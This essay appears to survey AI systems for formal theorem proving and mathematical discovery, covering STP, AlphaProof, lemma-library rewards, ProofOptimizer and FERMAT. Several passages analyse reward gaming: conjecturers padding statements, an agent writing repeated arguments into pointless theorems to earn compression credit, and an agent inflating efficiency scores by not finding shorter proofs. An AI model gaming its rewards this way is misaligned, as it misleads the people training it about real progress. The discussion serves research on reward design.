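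4. Give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved LeanWorkbook statements. Without this step, the conjecturer could settle on one topic where it happens to be good at writing hard problems.

The prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures in the Isabelle experiment, so it had far more correct proofs to learn from. In Lean, after 48 rounds with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, from a system that used expert iteration and started from a different model, so the doubling can't all be credited to the conjectures. The Isabelle runs are a cleaner test because Dong and Ma took copies of the model partway through training and continued some with conjectures and some without. The copies trained with conjectures improved faster.

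Proving 28.5% of the statements is also a better result than it seems, because many of them probably can't be proved. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were impossible to prove, for example because the original problem had left out an assumption. They estimate that only 38.7% to 68.5% of the collection is provable, which would mean STP had proved roughly two fifths to three quarters of the provable statements.

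The gains on other tests were uneven. With 3,200 attempts per problem, STP solved 65.0% of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, compared with 54.9% for a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point by ordinary reinforcement learning. On ProofNet, which has university-level problems, STP scored 23.9% and DeepSeek's model 22.0%. STP solved only 8 of 644 Putnam problems, far fewer than the provers of 2026 solve. Dong and Ma think a model is unlikely to learn university-level techniques from school problems alone, and STP's conjectures were mostly variations on the statements it started with.

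Three conjectures from the last round show what those variations were like. The conjecturer turned one starting theorem, that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, into a harder statement with a similar proof, 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for whole numbers n ≥ 1. Another conjecture replaced a particular number in an infinite sum with a variable a, but kept the unnecessary assumption that a is between 0 and 1. The third says that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so no mathematician would state it this way. Dong and Ma concede that it would be unlikely to appear in any dataset, but suggest that it may help the model connect algebra with number theory. They could well be right, since a statement can be good practice even if it is worthless as a theorem.

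### Aiming the practice at unsolved problems

*LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures still tended to cluster in particular topics, despite its filters and even when the starting theorems were varied. Bailey and colleagues, who included Dong and Ma, then gave the conjecturer a theorem that the prover had failed to prove, instead of one it had already proved, and had it write a related but simpler problem.

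If s is the share of attempts that solve the new problem, the conjecturer's reward is

(1 − s) × (a language model's rating of the problem)

The reward is 0 if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise, a problem that the prover solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875 times its rating. The rating depends on whether the problem is relevant to the unsolved theorem and cleanly stated.

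When the researchers removed the rating, over 80% of the generated problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", and they became long and convoluted. With the rating, the share of such conclusions stayed close to that in the original problems. In one case, the unsolved theorem concerned the lengths of some sides, and the conjecturer wrote a version that assumed which sides were longer. This was a sensible intermediate step, because a proof of the original needs to consider such cases separately.

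Bailey and colleagues worked with 3,323 problems. They estimate from the shape of the learning curves that their method would eventually solve 7% more problems than reinforcement learning alone. After 200 rounds, their model had solved more of the problems than a model nearly 100 times its size could solve in four attempts each. But the small model had by then made around 1,600 attempts at each problem, so the comparison reflects the effect of practice more than the effect of size.

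The rating reflects a small amount of human mathematical taste. Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems during a long trial run, noted their flaws, and instructed the rating model to give lower scores to problems with those flaws.

### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

AlphaProof also relies on people for its problems, but in very large numbers. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. There are more statements than problems because the researchers requested several translations of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved.

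Many of these translations are wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the final translator got 60% right at the first attempt. But AlphaProof can still train on a mistranslated problem, because it is rewarded for disproving statements as well as proving them. It can therefore learn from many faulty statements that STP's prover would try and fail to prove.

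A program called the matchmaker selects the statements AlphaProof works on. It favours those that AlphaProof has rarely tried, or has proved in some recent attempts but not others. It gives low priority to statements that AlphaProof always or never proves, and drops those that AlphaProof has disproved. Hubert and colleagues call this priority "interestingness", though mathematicians mean something very different by the word. A statement can stop being interesting in this sense because AlphaProof has become better at proving it.

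Later systems have used similar curricula. The matchmaker in *NanoProof* (2026), an open system modelled on AlphaProof, also favours theorems at the edge of the prover's ability. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) instead uses a fixed order, from easy to medium to hard problems, and credits this order with some of the skill its prover had before reinforcement learning.

The translation that produced the curriculum took about 100,000 TPU days (one TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), compared with about 80,000 for the main training.

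### Training on variants of one problem

For each problem it still cannot solve after this training, AlphaProof builds a separate curriculum. Gemini writes variants of the problem, guided by 791 examples of problems paired with variants. It simplifies and generalises the problem, proposes lemmas and looks for analogies, then uses the most promising variants as starting points for more. This produces hundreds of thousands of Lean statements for a single problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the original problem and its variants together, with the matchmaker again choosing what to attempt.

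Suppose the target is to determine which primes are sums of two squares. One variant might ask for a proof that 7 is not a sum of two squares. A harder one might ask for a proof that this holds for every prime of the form 4k + 3, and an analogy might replace a² + b² with a² + 2b². A model that fails every attempt at the target can succeed at the first variant, learn from it and then do better at the next. This shortens the search in the same way as checking ten choices one at a time, if there are intermediate variants and solving each one helps with the next.

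Hubert and colleagues tested the method on 258 past Olympiad problems and 189 Putnam problems:

| Average computing per problem | Method | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | Search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | Search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

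AlphaProof solved about 15 percentage points more of the problems after training on variants than with the longest search, but the training used 1,000 times as much computing power. Between the first two rows, each tenfold increase in searching added about four points. If gains had continued at that rate up to 500 TPU days, search alone would have solved about 56% of the Olympiad problems and 53% of the Putnam ones. Longer searches probably bring diminishing returns, so the advantage of the variants is likely to be larger than this extrapolation suggests. Still, the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variants and how much from the extra computing.

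At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after two to three days of training on variants of each, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand.

AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. On past Olympiad problems, the version trained on variants was also weakest in combinatorics, solving 20.3% of the problems, compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra. This may be partly because combinatorics is harder to write in Lean. The translator got only a third of its combinatorics problems right, and the experts failed to formalise one of the 2024 problems within the first day.

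Hubert and colleagues write that competition problems use a known, fixed library of concepts, whereas research also requires theory building, which they describe as "the continuous expansion of this library with new concepts".

### When a curriculum can keep growing

STP and AlphaProof both rely on the assumption that practising on one problem makes it possible to solve others. Chen and Li worked out a condition under which this can continue indefinitely. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them if every prover in a given class has similar success rates on both. If the success rates on linked theorems differ by at most 40 percentage points, a prover that succeeds at least 80% of the time on one theorem will succeed at least 40% of the time on each theorem linked to it.

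In each round, the conjecturer moves from theorems in the current training set to random neighbours, and the system discards any neighbours the prover solves less than 40% of the time. The prover trains on the rest until it has learned most of them, then the next round starts from there. So the prover can always earn rewards, and progress depends on having enough new neighbours.

Take any finite set A of theorems. In the simplest case, where the conjecturer picks each neighbour with equal probability, count the links from A to theorems outside it, and count all the link ends at theorems in A. Chen and Li's condition is that there is some fixed number κ (kappa) for which

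link ends in A ≤ κ × links leading out of A

for every such A. In other words, a fixed fraction of the links must always lead to something new, however much the prover already knows. If training were perfect, the number of known theorems after t rounds would then be at least

C × [1 / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]²ᵗ

where C is a constant that depends on the starting set. For κ = 2, this guaranteed number grows by about 31% per round. A network in which every theorem has four neighbours and the links never form a loop meets that condition. For κ = 10 it grows by only 1% per round and takes about 70 rounds to double.

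The condition can easily fail, as it does for a subject made up only of the sums 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on, each linked to the next. A block of consecutive sums has at most two links leading out of it, however long it is, so no κ is large enough for all blocks. The prover could add at most two theorems per round. Chen and Li ran no experiments, and nobody knows whether the network of real theorems meets their condition.

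### Why the problems become needlessly complicated

Chen and Li point out that a system could prove exponentially many theorems without proving anything interesting, because the theorems could all be increasingly complicated arithmetic problems. Conjecturers do tend to drift toward complicated but uninteresting statements, as MINIMO's did. Bailey and colleagues blame the reward, which a conjecturer can raise by padding its statements. Chen and Li's analysis suggests that the shape of the network is also a cause, since it would be a problem even for a conjecturer that moved at random and had no reward.

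Suppose theorems come in clusters of 1,000 that rely on roughly the same idea, and each theorem is linked to the other 999 in its cluster and to five in other clusters. A random step leaves the cluster with probability 5/1,004, or about once in 200 steps, so the conjecturer will produce many variations on one idea before it reaches another.

Chen and Li's proposed conjecturer looks a few steps ahead and gives less weight to neighbours that lead to the same places. In this example, it treats the 999 similar neighbours as roughly one option and the other five as one option each, so it leaves the cluster about five times in six.

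The same idea gives a measure of how diverse a training set is. Start from a theorem in the set and take τ random steps. Let q(x) be the chance of ending at theorem x, and let π(x) be the share of time that an endless random walk would spend there. Then

diversity = 1 / (sum over all x of q(x)² / π(x))

Suppose there are 10,000 theorems and an endless walk would visit them all equally often. If the τ steps are equally likely to end at any of 1,000 theorems, the diversity is 0.1. If they are equally likely to end at any of the 10,000, it is 1, the maximum. A set of padded variations on one theorem scores low because the walks from them all end in the same small region.

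This deals with padding in a more principled way than a filter on proof length, although it depends on knowing which theorems are neighbours. But it treats all regions alike, so a cluster of pointless statements adds as much diversity as an equally large and well-connected cluster about primes. The conjecturer in the analysis also works from one theorem at a time and can't combine two known results into a third, as Chen and Li acknowledge. This leaves out steps like connecting two fields, which is how the unit distance conjecture was disproved.

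### Open conjectures as training targets

All these curricula end in problems that somebody has already solved or that a model has just made up. A trainer could extend them with open conjectures, ordered from easy to hard. In 2024 this would have been pointless, because provers would have failed at nearly all of them. By late 2026 models had settled many open problems, so some open conjectures must now be at the edge of what they can do.

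No one appears to have published a system trained this way. The closest is a review form in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), where an AI agent can search the literature and run calculations before it judges a conjecture. The agent scores each conjecture from 1 to 3 on three measures: ambition, from a routine exercise to a major open problem; whether the proof would need fundamentally new ideas; and interest, from a result few people would care about to one that would significantly advance its area. A trainer could start with conjectures that score 1 for ambition and work upwards, giving more weight to those with high interest scores.

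The ordering would be much less reliable than STP's or AlphaProof's. Those systems measure difficulty by counting successes, but the count is 0 for any conjecture that nobody has proved, so somebody would have to guess whether it is slightly too hard or hopeless. Dong and Ma argued in 2025 that there are probably too few open problems for a model to learn from them how to solve others. Agents could fix that by writing new conjectures, but we would then have to rely on the scores for interest to pick out the worthwhile ones, and those scores are subjective ratings from one model.

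### A curriculum for the quintic

If a trainer in 1770 had used AlphaProof's method on the statement that no formula solves the general quintic, the variants might well have included Lagrange's finding that a suitable expression in four roots takes only three values, and the fact that no expression in five roots takes three or four. Proving these would have earned rewards decades before Abel's proof. This improves on a single reward for the final theorem.

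Gemini also writes generalisations, so one of the variants might have been Galois's question of which equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots. But once AlphaProof proves its target, the matchmaker stops assigning the target and all its variants. This saves computing power and makes sense in a competition. If the quintic had been the target, the matchmaker would have dropped Galois's question in 1824, when it became the most interesting question left.

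Even if a trainer let the system continue, it would have no lasting way to introduce the concept of a group. STP and AlphaProof state their problems using the definitions already in their libraries. AlphaProof can name a new object in the middle of a proof, but the name disappears when the proof is finished. It also loses a point for every step, so introducing an object raises its score only if the object shortens that same proof. The Gaussian integers would not shorten the proof of the two-squares theorem, so AlphaProof would gain nothing by introducing them there, even if they might have shortened many later proofs.

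## Lemma libraries: rewarding results that shorten later proofs

A trainer could encourage a system like AlphaProof to name objects for later use by rewarding results that shorten later proofs. Mathematicians already work this way when they turn an argument they keep repeating into a lemma, a small theorem that other proofs can cite.

### When a lemma saves space

Suppose twelve proofs each contain the same 40-line argument, for a total of 480 lines. If the argument instead appears once, as the proof of a lemma, and each of the twelve proofs cites that lemma in one line, the total is 40 + 12 = 52 lines.

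Barkeshli and colleagues give a formula for this saving, taken from research on finding reusable pieces of computer programs. If P is a body of mathematics and A is a new lemma or definition, the utility of A is

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten to use A)

In the example, this is 480 − 40 − 12 = 428 lines. A computer can calculate it without anybody judging whether the lemma is interesting, but the result depends on how many proofs use the lemma:

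| Proofs that use the lemma | Lines without it | Lines with it | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| 1 | 40 | 41 | −1 |
| 2 | 80 | 42 | 38 |
| 12 | 480 | 52 | 428 |

A new lemma therefore starts with a negative score, and the agent that proved it gets no reward until the lemma is used a second time. But credit assignment is easier than with most delayed rewards, because each citation records which lemma helped.

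### An agent that turns theorems into single moves

The agent that Ota and colleagues built grows a library of this kind. It starts with three axioms:

1. A → (B → A)
2. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
3. (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

Its one rule of inference derives Y from X and X → Y. The agent keeps its formulas in a stack and has four possible actions. It can put any of the three axioms on top, or apply the rule to the top two formulas. The letters can stand for any formulas, and a program works out the substitutions needed for the rule to apply.

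Proving A → A takes five actions. The agent puts axiom 1 on the stack twice, puts axiom 2 on top, and applies the rule. Axiom 2 starts with A → (B → C), which matches axiom 1 if C stands for A, so the result is (A → B) → (A → A). The agent applies the rule again, matching A → B with the remaining copy of axiom 1, and gets A → A.

Whenever only one formula is left on the stack, the agent has proved it, even if it was aiming for something else. The formula joins a list of future goals, and the policy is trained to imitate the actions that led to it, much as MINIMO learned from its failed proofs. The agent gets no numerical reward, and its theorems aren't judged for their worth until the end of each generation of about 205,000 attempts, when a program picks some for the library.

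The program first removes any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, (A → B) → (A → B) goes if A → A is on the list. It then ranks the rest by how reliably the agent can prove them again. If the agent has had a theorem as its goal n times and succeeded m times, the estimate is

(m + 1) / (n + 2)

A theorem with no successes in eight tries gets an estimate of 0.1, and one with no successes in a single try gets 0.33, so one unlucky failure doesn't rank a theorem ahead of one that has failed repeatedly. The program keeps the theorems with the lowest estimates, because a lemma saves the most work when it would be hard for the agent to prove again.

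Each theorem in the library becomes a new action that puts the theorem on the stack in one move. Ota and colleagues added 20 theorems after the first generation, then 10, 5, 2 and 1, for a total of 38. They trained a new policy from scratch each time because the set of actions had changed.

These actions matter a lot because every attempt ends after seven moves. Seven moves are enough to put four formulas on the stack and apply the rule three times. In the second generation, each of those four formulas can be a theorem that took seven moves to prove, so a seven-move proof can replace 4 × 7 + 3 = 31 original moves. By the sixth generation the limit is 8,191 original moves, although the real proofs may well have been much shorter.

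The library also makes the search wider. With 24 actions in the second generation, there are up to 24⁷ sequences of seven moves, or about 4.6 billion, compared with 16,384 when there were only four actions. Barkeshli and colleagues warn about this drawback of abstractions in general. But there are about a billion times as many sequences of 31 original moves as there are sequences of seven with the library, so a library is well worth having if it contains the right theorems.

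Neither of the two tests in Ota and colleagues' program checks whether later proofs reuse a theorem. A general theorem that is hard to prove again could still be useless. Testing for reuse, as *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* does, is closer to what a trainer wants, but it means waiting for later proofs. The program's tests give an immediate answer, but it is only a guess about usefulness.

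### How much did reuse help?

The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including slightly more of Kleene's statements than GPT-5 proved. GPT-5 had only one attempt at each statement, while the agent made about 1.2 million attempts in all. However, the agent never saw Kleene's list.

The number of discovered theorems rose over the generations, which suggests that the library helped, but Ota and colleagues report no run without it. An agent without a library could never prove a theorem that needs more than the limit of seven moves, so a fair comparison would let that agent write longer proofs.

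The nearest evidence comes from giving the library to other models. GPT-4o and the versions of GPT-5 all proved more of Kleene's statements when their prompts included the agent's theorems. The published examples make this less impressive than it sounds. One goal that GPT-5 could prove only with help was

(A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C))

and one of the lemmas it used was, with the letters renamed,

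(B → C) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

This is the same statement with its two assumptions swapped. The same is true of one lemma in another of the three examples. Swapping assumptions takes work in such a bare system, so these lemmas helped, but they were close to being the answers.

Researchers have tested an earlier system, LEGO-Prover, without reuse, and the results were discouraging. LEGO-Prover asks a language model to write potentially useful lemmas, then stores them and offers them to the model on other problems. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) found that no lemma appeared word for word in more than one of 189 successful proofs that LEGO-Prover produced with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of high-school competition problems, compared with 23.1% for a simpler method without a library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about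 six times as much computing power, and its score fell to 23.8% when both methods had the same amount.

In an earlier paper, *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), the same researchers gave each problem its own store of lemmas, so that no lemma from one problem could be used in another. The system did about as well as before, but they tried this on only 12 problems, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit from sharing lemmas.

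LEGO-Prover used models that are weak by the standards of late 2026, and competition problems may not share many lemmas. It also never trained a model on whether other proofs used its lemmas. Its failure is therefore little evidence about whether rewarding reuse would work. But it does show that a model can fill a library with thousands of lemmas that each serve one problem, even when it is told to write reusable ones.

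### Rewarding short proofs directly

A trainer who doesn't want to wait for lemmas to be reused could reward shorter proofs instead. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProofOptimizer* because provers rewarded only for correctness tend to write very long proofs. One system's Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was 4,357 lines long.

Their model receives a correct proof x and writes a new proof y of the same theorem. If Lean accepts y and it is no longer than x, the reward is

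R(x, y) = (length of x − length of y) / length of x

and otherwise it is 0. Length here means the number of tokens, the small units into which Lean code divides. In the best-known example from the paper, the proof shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76, which would earn a reward of 0.93.

Gu and colleagues also trained a version by imitation, on its own most successful shortenings. With one try per proof of a Putnam problem, the rewarded version cut the length by 14.9% on average and the imitating version by 8.2%. When each kept the best of 32 tries, the imitating version cut 26.3% and the rewarded version 21.1%. When training provers, He and colleagues saw a similar pattern. After repeatedly shortening each proof, the imitating version eventually cut the length by 87% for high-school problems and 57% for Putnam problems.

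Shorter proofs are sometimes clearer. The 1,097-token proof was of the equation

22/7 − π = ∫₀¹ x⁴(1 − x)⁴ / (1 + x²) dx

The 76-token proof rewrites the fraction as x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²), which a person could integrate by hand, and leaves the rest to automated commands. It therefore shows the reader the one step worth knowing.

But some of the shortened proofs replaced an argument with a command to check every case. If a claim is about the numbers from 1 to 100, such a command may be the shortest proof, but it doesn't explain why the claim is true. Gu and colleagues noticed these proofs because the proofs ran much more slowly. When they selected proofs by the computing effort Lean needs instead of by length, the slow ones disappeared. Neither measure shows whether people find a proof easier to follow, and the readable edition of the Riemann proof is much longer than the compact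 one.

A more serious problem for building theories is that this reward applies to one proof at a time, while the saving from a good concept only appears across many proofs. Stating a 40-line argument as a lemma adds a line, so if the argument is used only once, the model is rewarded for removing the lemma. It would also be rewarded more for proving the two-squares theorem with the line of algebra than with the Gaussian integers.

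### Theories as compression

*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) proposes applying this idea to mathematics as a whole. It suggests that a good library of theorems takes little space to write down but puts many provable statements within reach, say within k steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it to the library improves this balance. Sanderson similarly suggests rewarding proofs that need only small concepts.

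The proposal handles some kinds of padding well. A theorem that joins a hundred others with "and" takes about as much space as the hundred, so adding it gains nothing. Adding an ugly variant of a known theorem also gains nothing, unless the variant is shorter or makes other statements easier to prove.

Nobody can compute this score exactly, because it involves every provable statement. Bengio and Whitammer suggest estimating it from how, and how often, proofs use each theorem. They also propose a test in which a model learns from the library and then guesses which unseen statements are provable. They ran no experiments on either idea.

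In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that the mathematics people value compresses unusually well. They modeled such mathematics on the way we write numbers. Writing 999,999 takes 999,999 tally marks, but only 54 symbols if each power of ten has its own symbol (nine copies of each of six symbols). A few well-chosen abbreviations therefore shorten numbers enormously. But they proved that for arbitrary strings of symbols, even a much larger set of abbreviations shortens the hardest strings by at most a constant factor.

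They then measured about 460,000 definitions and theorems in Mathlib. An entry's depth is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to Lean's basic terms. With each extra level of depth, the typical entry roughly doubled in length when written out in full, but as written in Mathlib it stayed at around 50 to 120 tokens, even hundreds of levels deep. This pattern is much closer to the model of numbers than to the model of arbitrary strings.

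This pattern is good evidence that the mathematics in Mathlib compresses well, but not that everything that compresses well is worthwhile. Some of it probably reflects style, because Mathlib contributors try to write short entries that build on earlier ones. Aksenov and colleagues say that nobody has yet systematically compared their measures with people's judgments of interest.

They also found little compression when they counted only definition-like entries as abbreviations. If that holds more widely, a reward for compression would go mainly to lemmas. Definitions might get little direct credit, even where nobody could have stated the lemmas without them.

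### Scores that don't wait for reuse

To score a result immediately, a trainer can compare its statement with its proof. Barkeshli and colleagues define the efficiency of a statement P as

E(P) = m(P) / l(P)

where l(P) is the length of the statement and m(P) is the total length of all the statements in its simplest proof. A 20-symbol theorem whose simplest proof takes 4,000 symbols has an efficiency of 200. Citing such a theorem saves a lot of writing, which is why they think efficiency might indicate importance.

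In practice a trainer would have to use the shortest known proof, so an agent could get a higher score by failing to find a shorter one. Efficiency also doesn't depend on whether anybody cites the theorem. The rule that norms multiply would do as badly on efficiency as on MINIMO's difficulty score, however many later proofs relied on it.

Aksenov and colleagues propose a very similar ratio and show how it can go wrong. Take the theorem that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. A short expression can describe an enormous k, but every proof of the theorem must be at least about √k long. The ratio is therefore huge, and each k gives another such theorem. An agent would have to write out these proofs to collect the reward, which limits the problem, but with spare computing power it could always produce a longer one.

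Their other measure divides an entry's length when written out in full by its length in the library. This favours entries that rely on many layers of definitions, but a trivial entry can do that too. Mathlib's theorem that zero is an infinitesimal takes eight tokens and expands to about 3.6 × 10³¹ basic terms, so it would score extremely high.

To account for usefulness again, Aksenov and colleagues suggest a version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. It models someone wandering through the library, who usually moves from an entry to something it relies on but occasionally jumps to a random entry, with a preference for those that compress well. An entry's score is the share of time the wanderer spends there, so it rises if many well-visited entries rely on it. The statement that zero is infinitesimal would no longer get much credit for the definitions beneath it,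 unless its huge compression score attracted most of the jumps. The researchers warn that the settings need careful tuning, and they have not published a ranking.

### Which later proofs count

All the scores based on reuse require a choice of later proofs. The lemma in the first example scores 428 lines in a library with twelve uses for it and −40 in a library with none. Mathlib is an obvious choice, but it covers some subjects much better than others, so a lemma in a well-covered subject would have far more chances to be reused.

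The agent can't safely choose which proofs are used to measure savings. It could write the same 40-line argument into twelve pointless theorems, turn the argument into a lemma, and earn credit for saving 428 lines of repetition that it had created. The trainer would have to measure savings on proofs that the agent did not write, or on problems that somebody else selected, which brings back the specification gap.

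An agent that keeps only abstractions that already save space will also throw away any that are useful only through a later abstraction built on them, which can make the later one much slower to find. Barkeshli and colleagues guess that finding an abstraction of size c in a library of size N takes time of about N × bᶜ, where b is the number of options at each step. With b = 2, an abstraction of size 20 takes about 1,000,000 × N. If the agent can build it from two layers of size 10, finding one after the other takes only about 2,000 × N.

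Some valuable ideas never become lemmas. A program that looks for repeated statements could easily miss that two arguments both use Erdős's idea of random colouring. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that reusable, self-contained lemmas are harder to achieve in analysis than in algebra. If they are right, a reward for compression might favour algebra for reasons unrelated to its importance.

Group theory should do well under a reward for shortening later proofs. By 1850, mathematicians' work on equations, numbers and geometry included some arguments with the same structure. A program that searched all of that work for repetition might have found a use for an abstract definition of a group before Cayley published his in 1854, even if nobody had asked it a question about groups. That is an advantage over a reward for settling the quintic, because Abel settled it without the concept. But the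 program could have counted only the savings in the mathematics of 1850, when most of the proofs that now rely on groups did not yet exist.

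## FERMAT: learning which concepts are worth developing

A score based on reuse is available only after later proofs have used a concept. An agent building a theory has to choose which definitions to develop before then, so it needs an interestingness measure, a function that estimates a concept's value from the information the agent already has. Researchers wrote these measures by hand for decades. FERMAT, a system released in November 2025, uses a search program to generate them instead.

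### Measures written by hand

Lenat (1976), in *AM*, described a program that started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for building on them. One rule applies to any function whose results can be put in order, and directs AM to the inputs with the most extreme results. For example, the function that lists a number's divisors gives results that can be ordered by length, and apart from 1, the numbers with the shortest lists are the primes. AM reached primes this way, and it also conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. But some of the judgement about which concepts were interesting came from Lenat. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, counted 43 rules for rating concepts, 33 of which based the rating on how interesting something else was. A user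 could mark a concept as interesting by naming it, and these rules then raised the ratings of related concepts. AM could invent only about 170 concepts in a run, so steering it towards division made it much more likely to find primes.

Colton and colleagues' own program, HR, combines concepts using ten general rules. It gives priority to concepts that have few examples, sort objects in an unusual way or take few steps to construct, and the user decides how much each criterion counts. HR found 14 interesting number sequences that were missing from the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences, and all but one were apparently new to mathematics. It also led to the theorem that if a number's divisors add up to a prime, the number of divisors is prime too. For example, the five divisors of 16 (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) add up to 31, and both 5 and 31 are prime.

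### Building divisibility out of counting

FERMAT generalises HR so that a learning algorithm can control it. Tsoukalas and colleagues represent a theory as a graph whose nodes are definitions, conjectures and theorems. Arrows show which earlier nodes the agent used to make each new one. Definitions also have examples and counterexamples, such as (3, 6) and (3, 5) for "x divides y".

The agent extends the graph using nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures. A conjecture can state that one property implies another, that two definitions are equivalent, that nothing has a certain property, or that only the things on a short list have it. The agent can then send the conjecture to Z3, an automatic prover, which has two seconds to prove or refute it. Conjectures that Z3 proves become theorems.

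Suppose the agent knows only zero, equality and the successor function, which takes each number to the next. It can get to divisibility in three steps:

1. Repeat the successor function. Applying it four times to 3 gives 3 + 4, so this step defines addition.
2. Repeat addition, starting from zero. Adding 3 four times gives 3 × 4, so this defines multiplication.
3. Apply the "exists" rule to multiplication. The rule takes the relation x × z = y and removes z by requiring only that some z works:

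divides(x, y) means that there is a z with x × z = y

The pair (3, 12) satisfies this because z = 4 works, but (5, 12) doesn't. A rule called "size" can then count how many x divide a given y, which defines the number of divisors, usually written τ(y). For example, τ(12) = 6. Another rule, "specialize", can require this count to be 2, which defines the primes.

No step is difficult, but at each one the agent could have done many other things. Colton and colleagues write that HR can often turn one concept into about 20 new ones, and can combine any two concepts into a third. That gives around 245 options with 10 concepts and almost 7,000 with 100. Every useless definition therefore makes the next choice harder by adding more options.

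### Two rewards and a readable program

FERMAT has two rewards, which correspond fairly closely to the two gaps in training a model to build theories. The first depends on a list E of known concepts and results:

R(m) = 1 if the new item m is on the list E, and 0 otherwise

This is how FERMAT addresses the specification gap, since success means rediscovering what is on the list. But an agent may take many steps between targets, so the second reward is intrinsic. It is I(m, S), the score of m under the interestingness measure I in the current theory S. This reward is available at every step, which helps with the credit-assignment gap.

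At each step, a program uses the measure to score all the definitions in the theory and picks a few to work with, favouring high scores. It then lists the actions the agent could take with them, tries a sample, scores the results and chooses one, again favouring high scores. Training improves only the measure, and the aim is to find the one that leads the agent to the most targets.

Tsoukalas and colleagues search for it with a method they call EvoAbstract, in which every candidate measure is a short Python program:

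1. Show a language model, GPT-4o-mini, some of the best programs so far and ask it to write a better one.
2. Run the new program in 16 episodes of FERMAT, and score it by the average number of targets the agent finds.
3. In every eighth round, have the language model pick out useful pieces of code from the high-scoring programs and store them for later programs to use.

Without the third step, EvoAbstract is essentially FunSearch, an earlier method. EvoAbstract keeps four separate populations of programs so that they don't all become alike. The programs can look up facts about the graph, such as how many steps a concept took to construct or how many examples it has, but they can't see the list of targets.

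One advantage of a program over a neural network is that people can read it. The best program from the main run with zero, successor and equality adds up ten weighted terms. The largest weight, 0.2, goes to a term called influence:

influence = (ancestors + descendants) / (1 + concepts + conjectures)

A concept's ancestors are the items used to make it, and its descendants are the items the agent has made from it. In a theory with 19 concepts and conjectures, a concept with three ancestors and five descendants has an influence of 8/20 = 0.4, which adds 0.08 to its score.

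The code also shows that some names are misleading. The program's "uniqueness" term counts the examples of a concept that are not also counterexamples, then divides by one more than the number of examples. Nothing can be both an example and a counterexample, so a concept with ten different examples gets 10/11, even if five other concepts have exactly the same examples. The term mostly checks whether the concept has any examples, which is sensible but unrelated to uniqueness.

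### What the agent found in a minute

The list for number theory has 180 targets, drawn from an introductory textbook and a few famous conjectures. They range from the fact that everything equals itself to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Another 67 targets concern a finite field, a system of 27 elements that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Each episode lasted 60 seconds. Episodes that started from basic arithmetic already had addition, multiplication and divisibility.

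| How the agent chose | From zero, successor and equality | From basic arithmetic | In the finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Best hand-written measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 measures by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The figures are average numbers of targets per episode. Evolved measures did much better than hand-written ones in two of the three settings and slightly better in the other. Storing pieces of code, as EvoAbstract does, made no clear difference. Starting from basic arithmetic, EvoAbstract averaged only 1.57 more than FunSearch, and its average is uncertain by about 5 because its four runs had a standard deviation of 10.50. It did worse than FunSearch in the other two settings. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the stored code sped up the early rounds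 in those settings but later made the programs too similar, which they call abstraction "lock-in".

The best hand-written measure, which comes from HR, gives higher scores to concepts that take fewer steps to construct. The comparison is a little unfair to HR, because its users adjust the weights of its measures to suit their purpose, whereas Tsoukalas and colleagues tested the measures one at a time and then with equal weights. They also reimplemented HR's novelty measure with a formula that, as printed, gives higher scores to concepts that share their examples with many others. This is the reverse of novelty, so unless the formula is a misprint, we can learn little from the measure's poor result.

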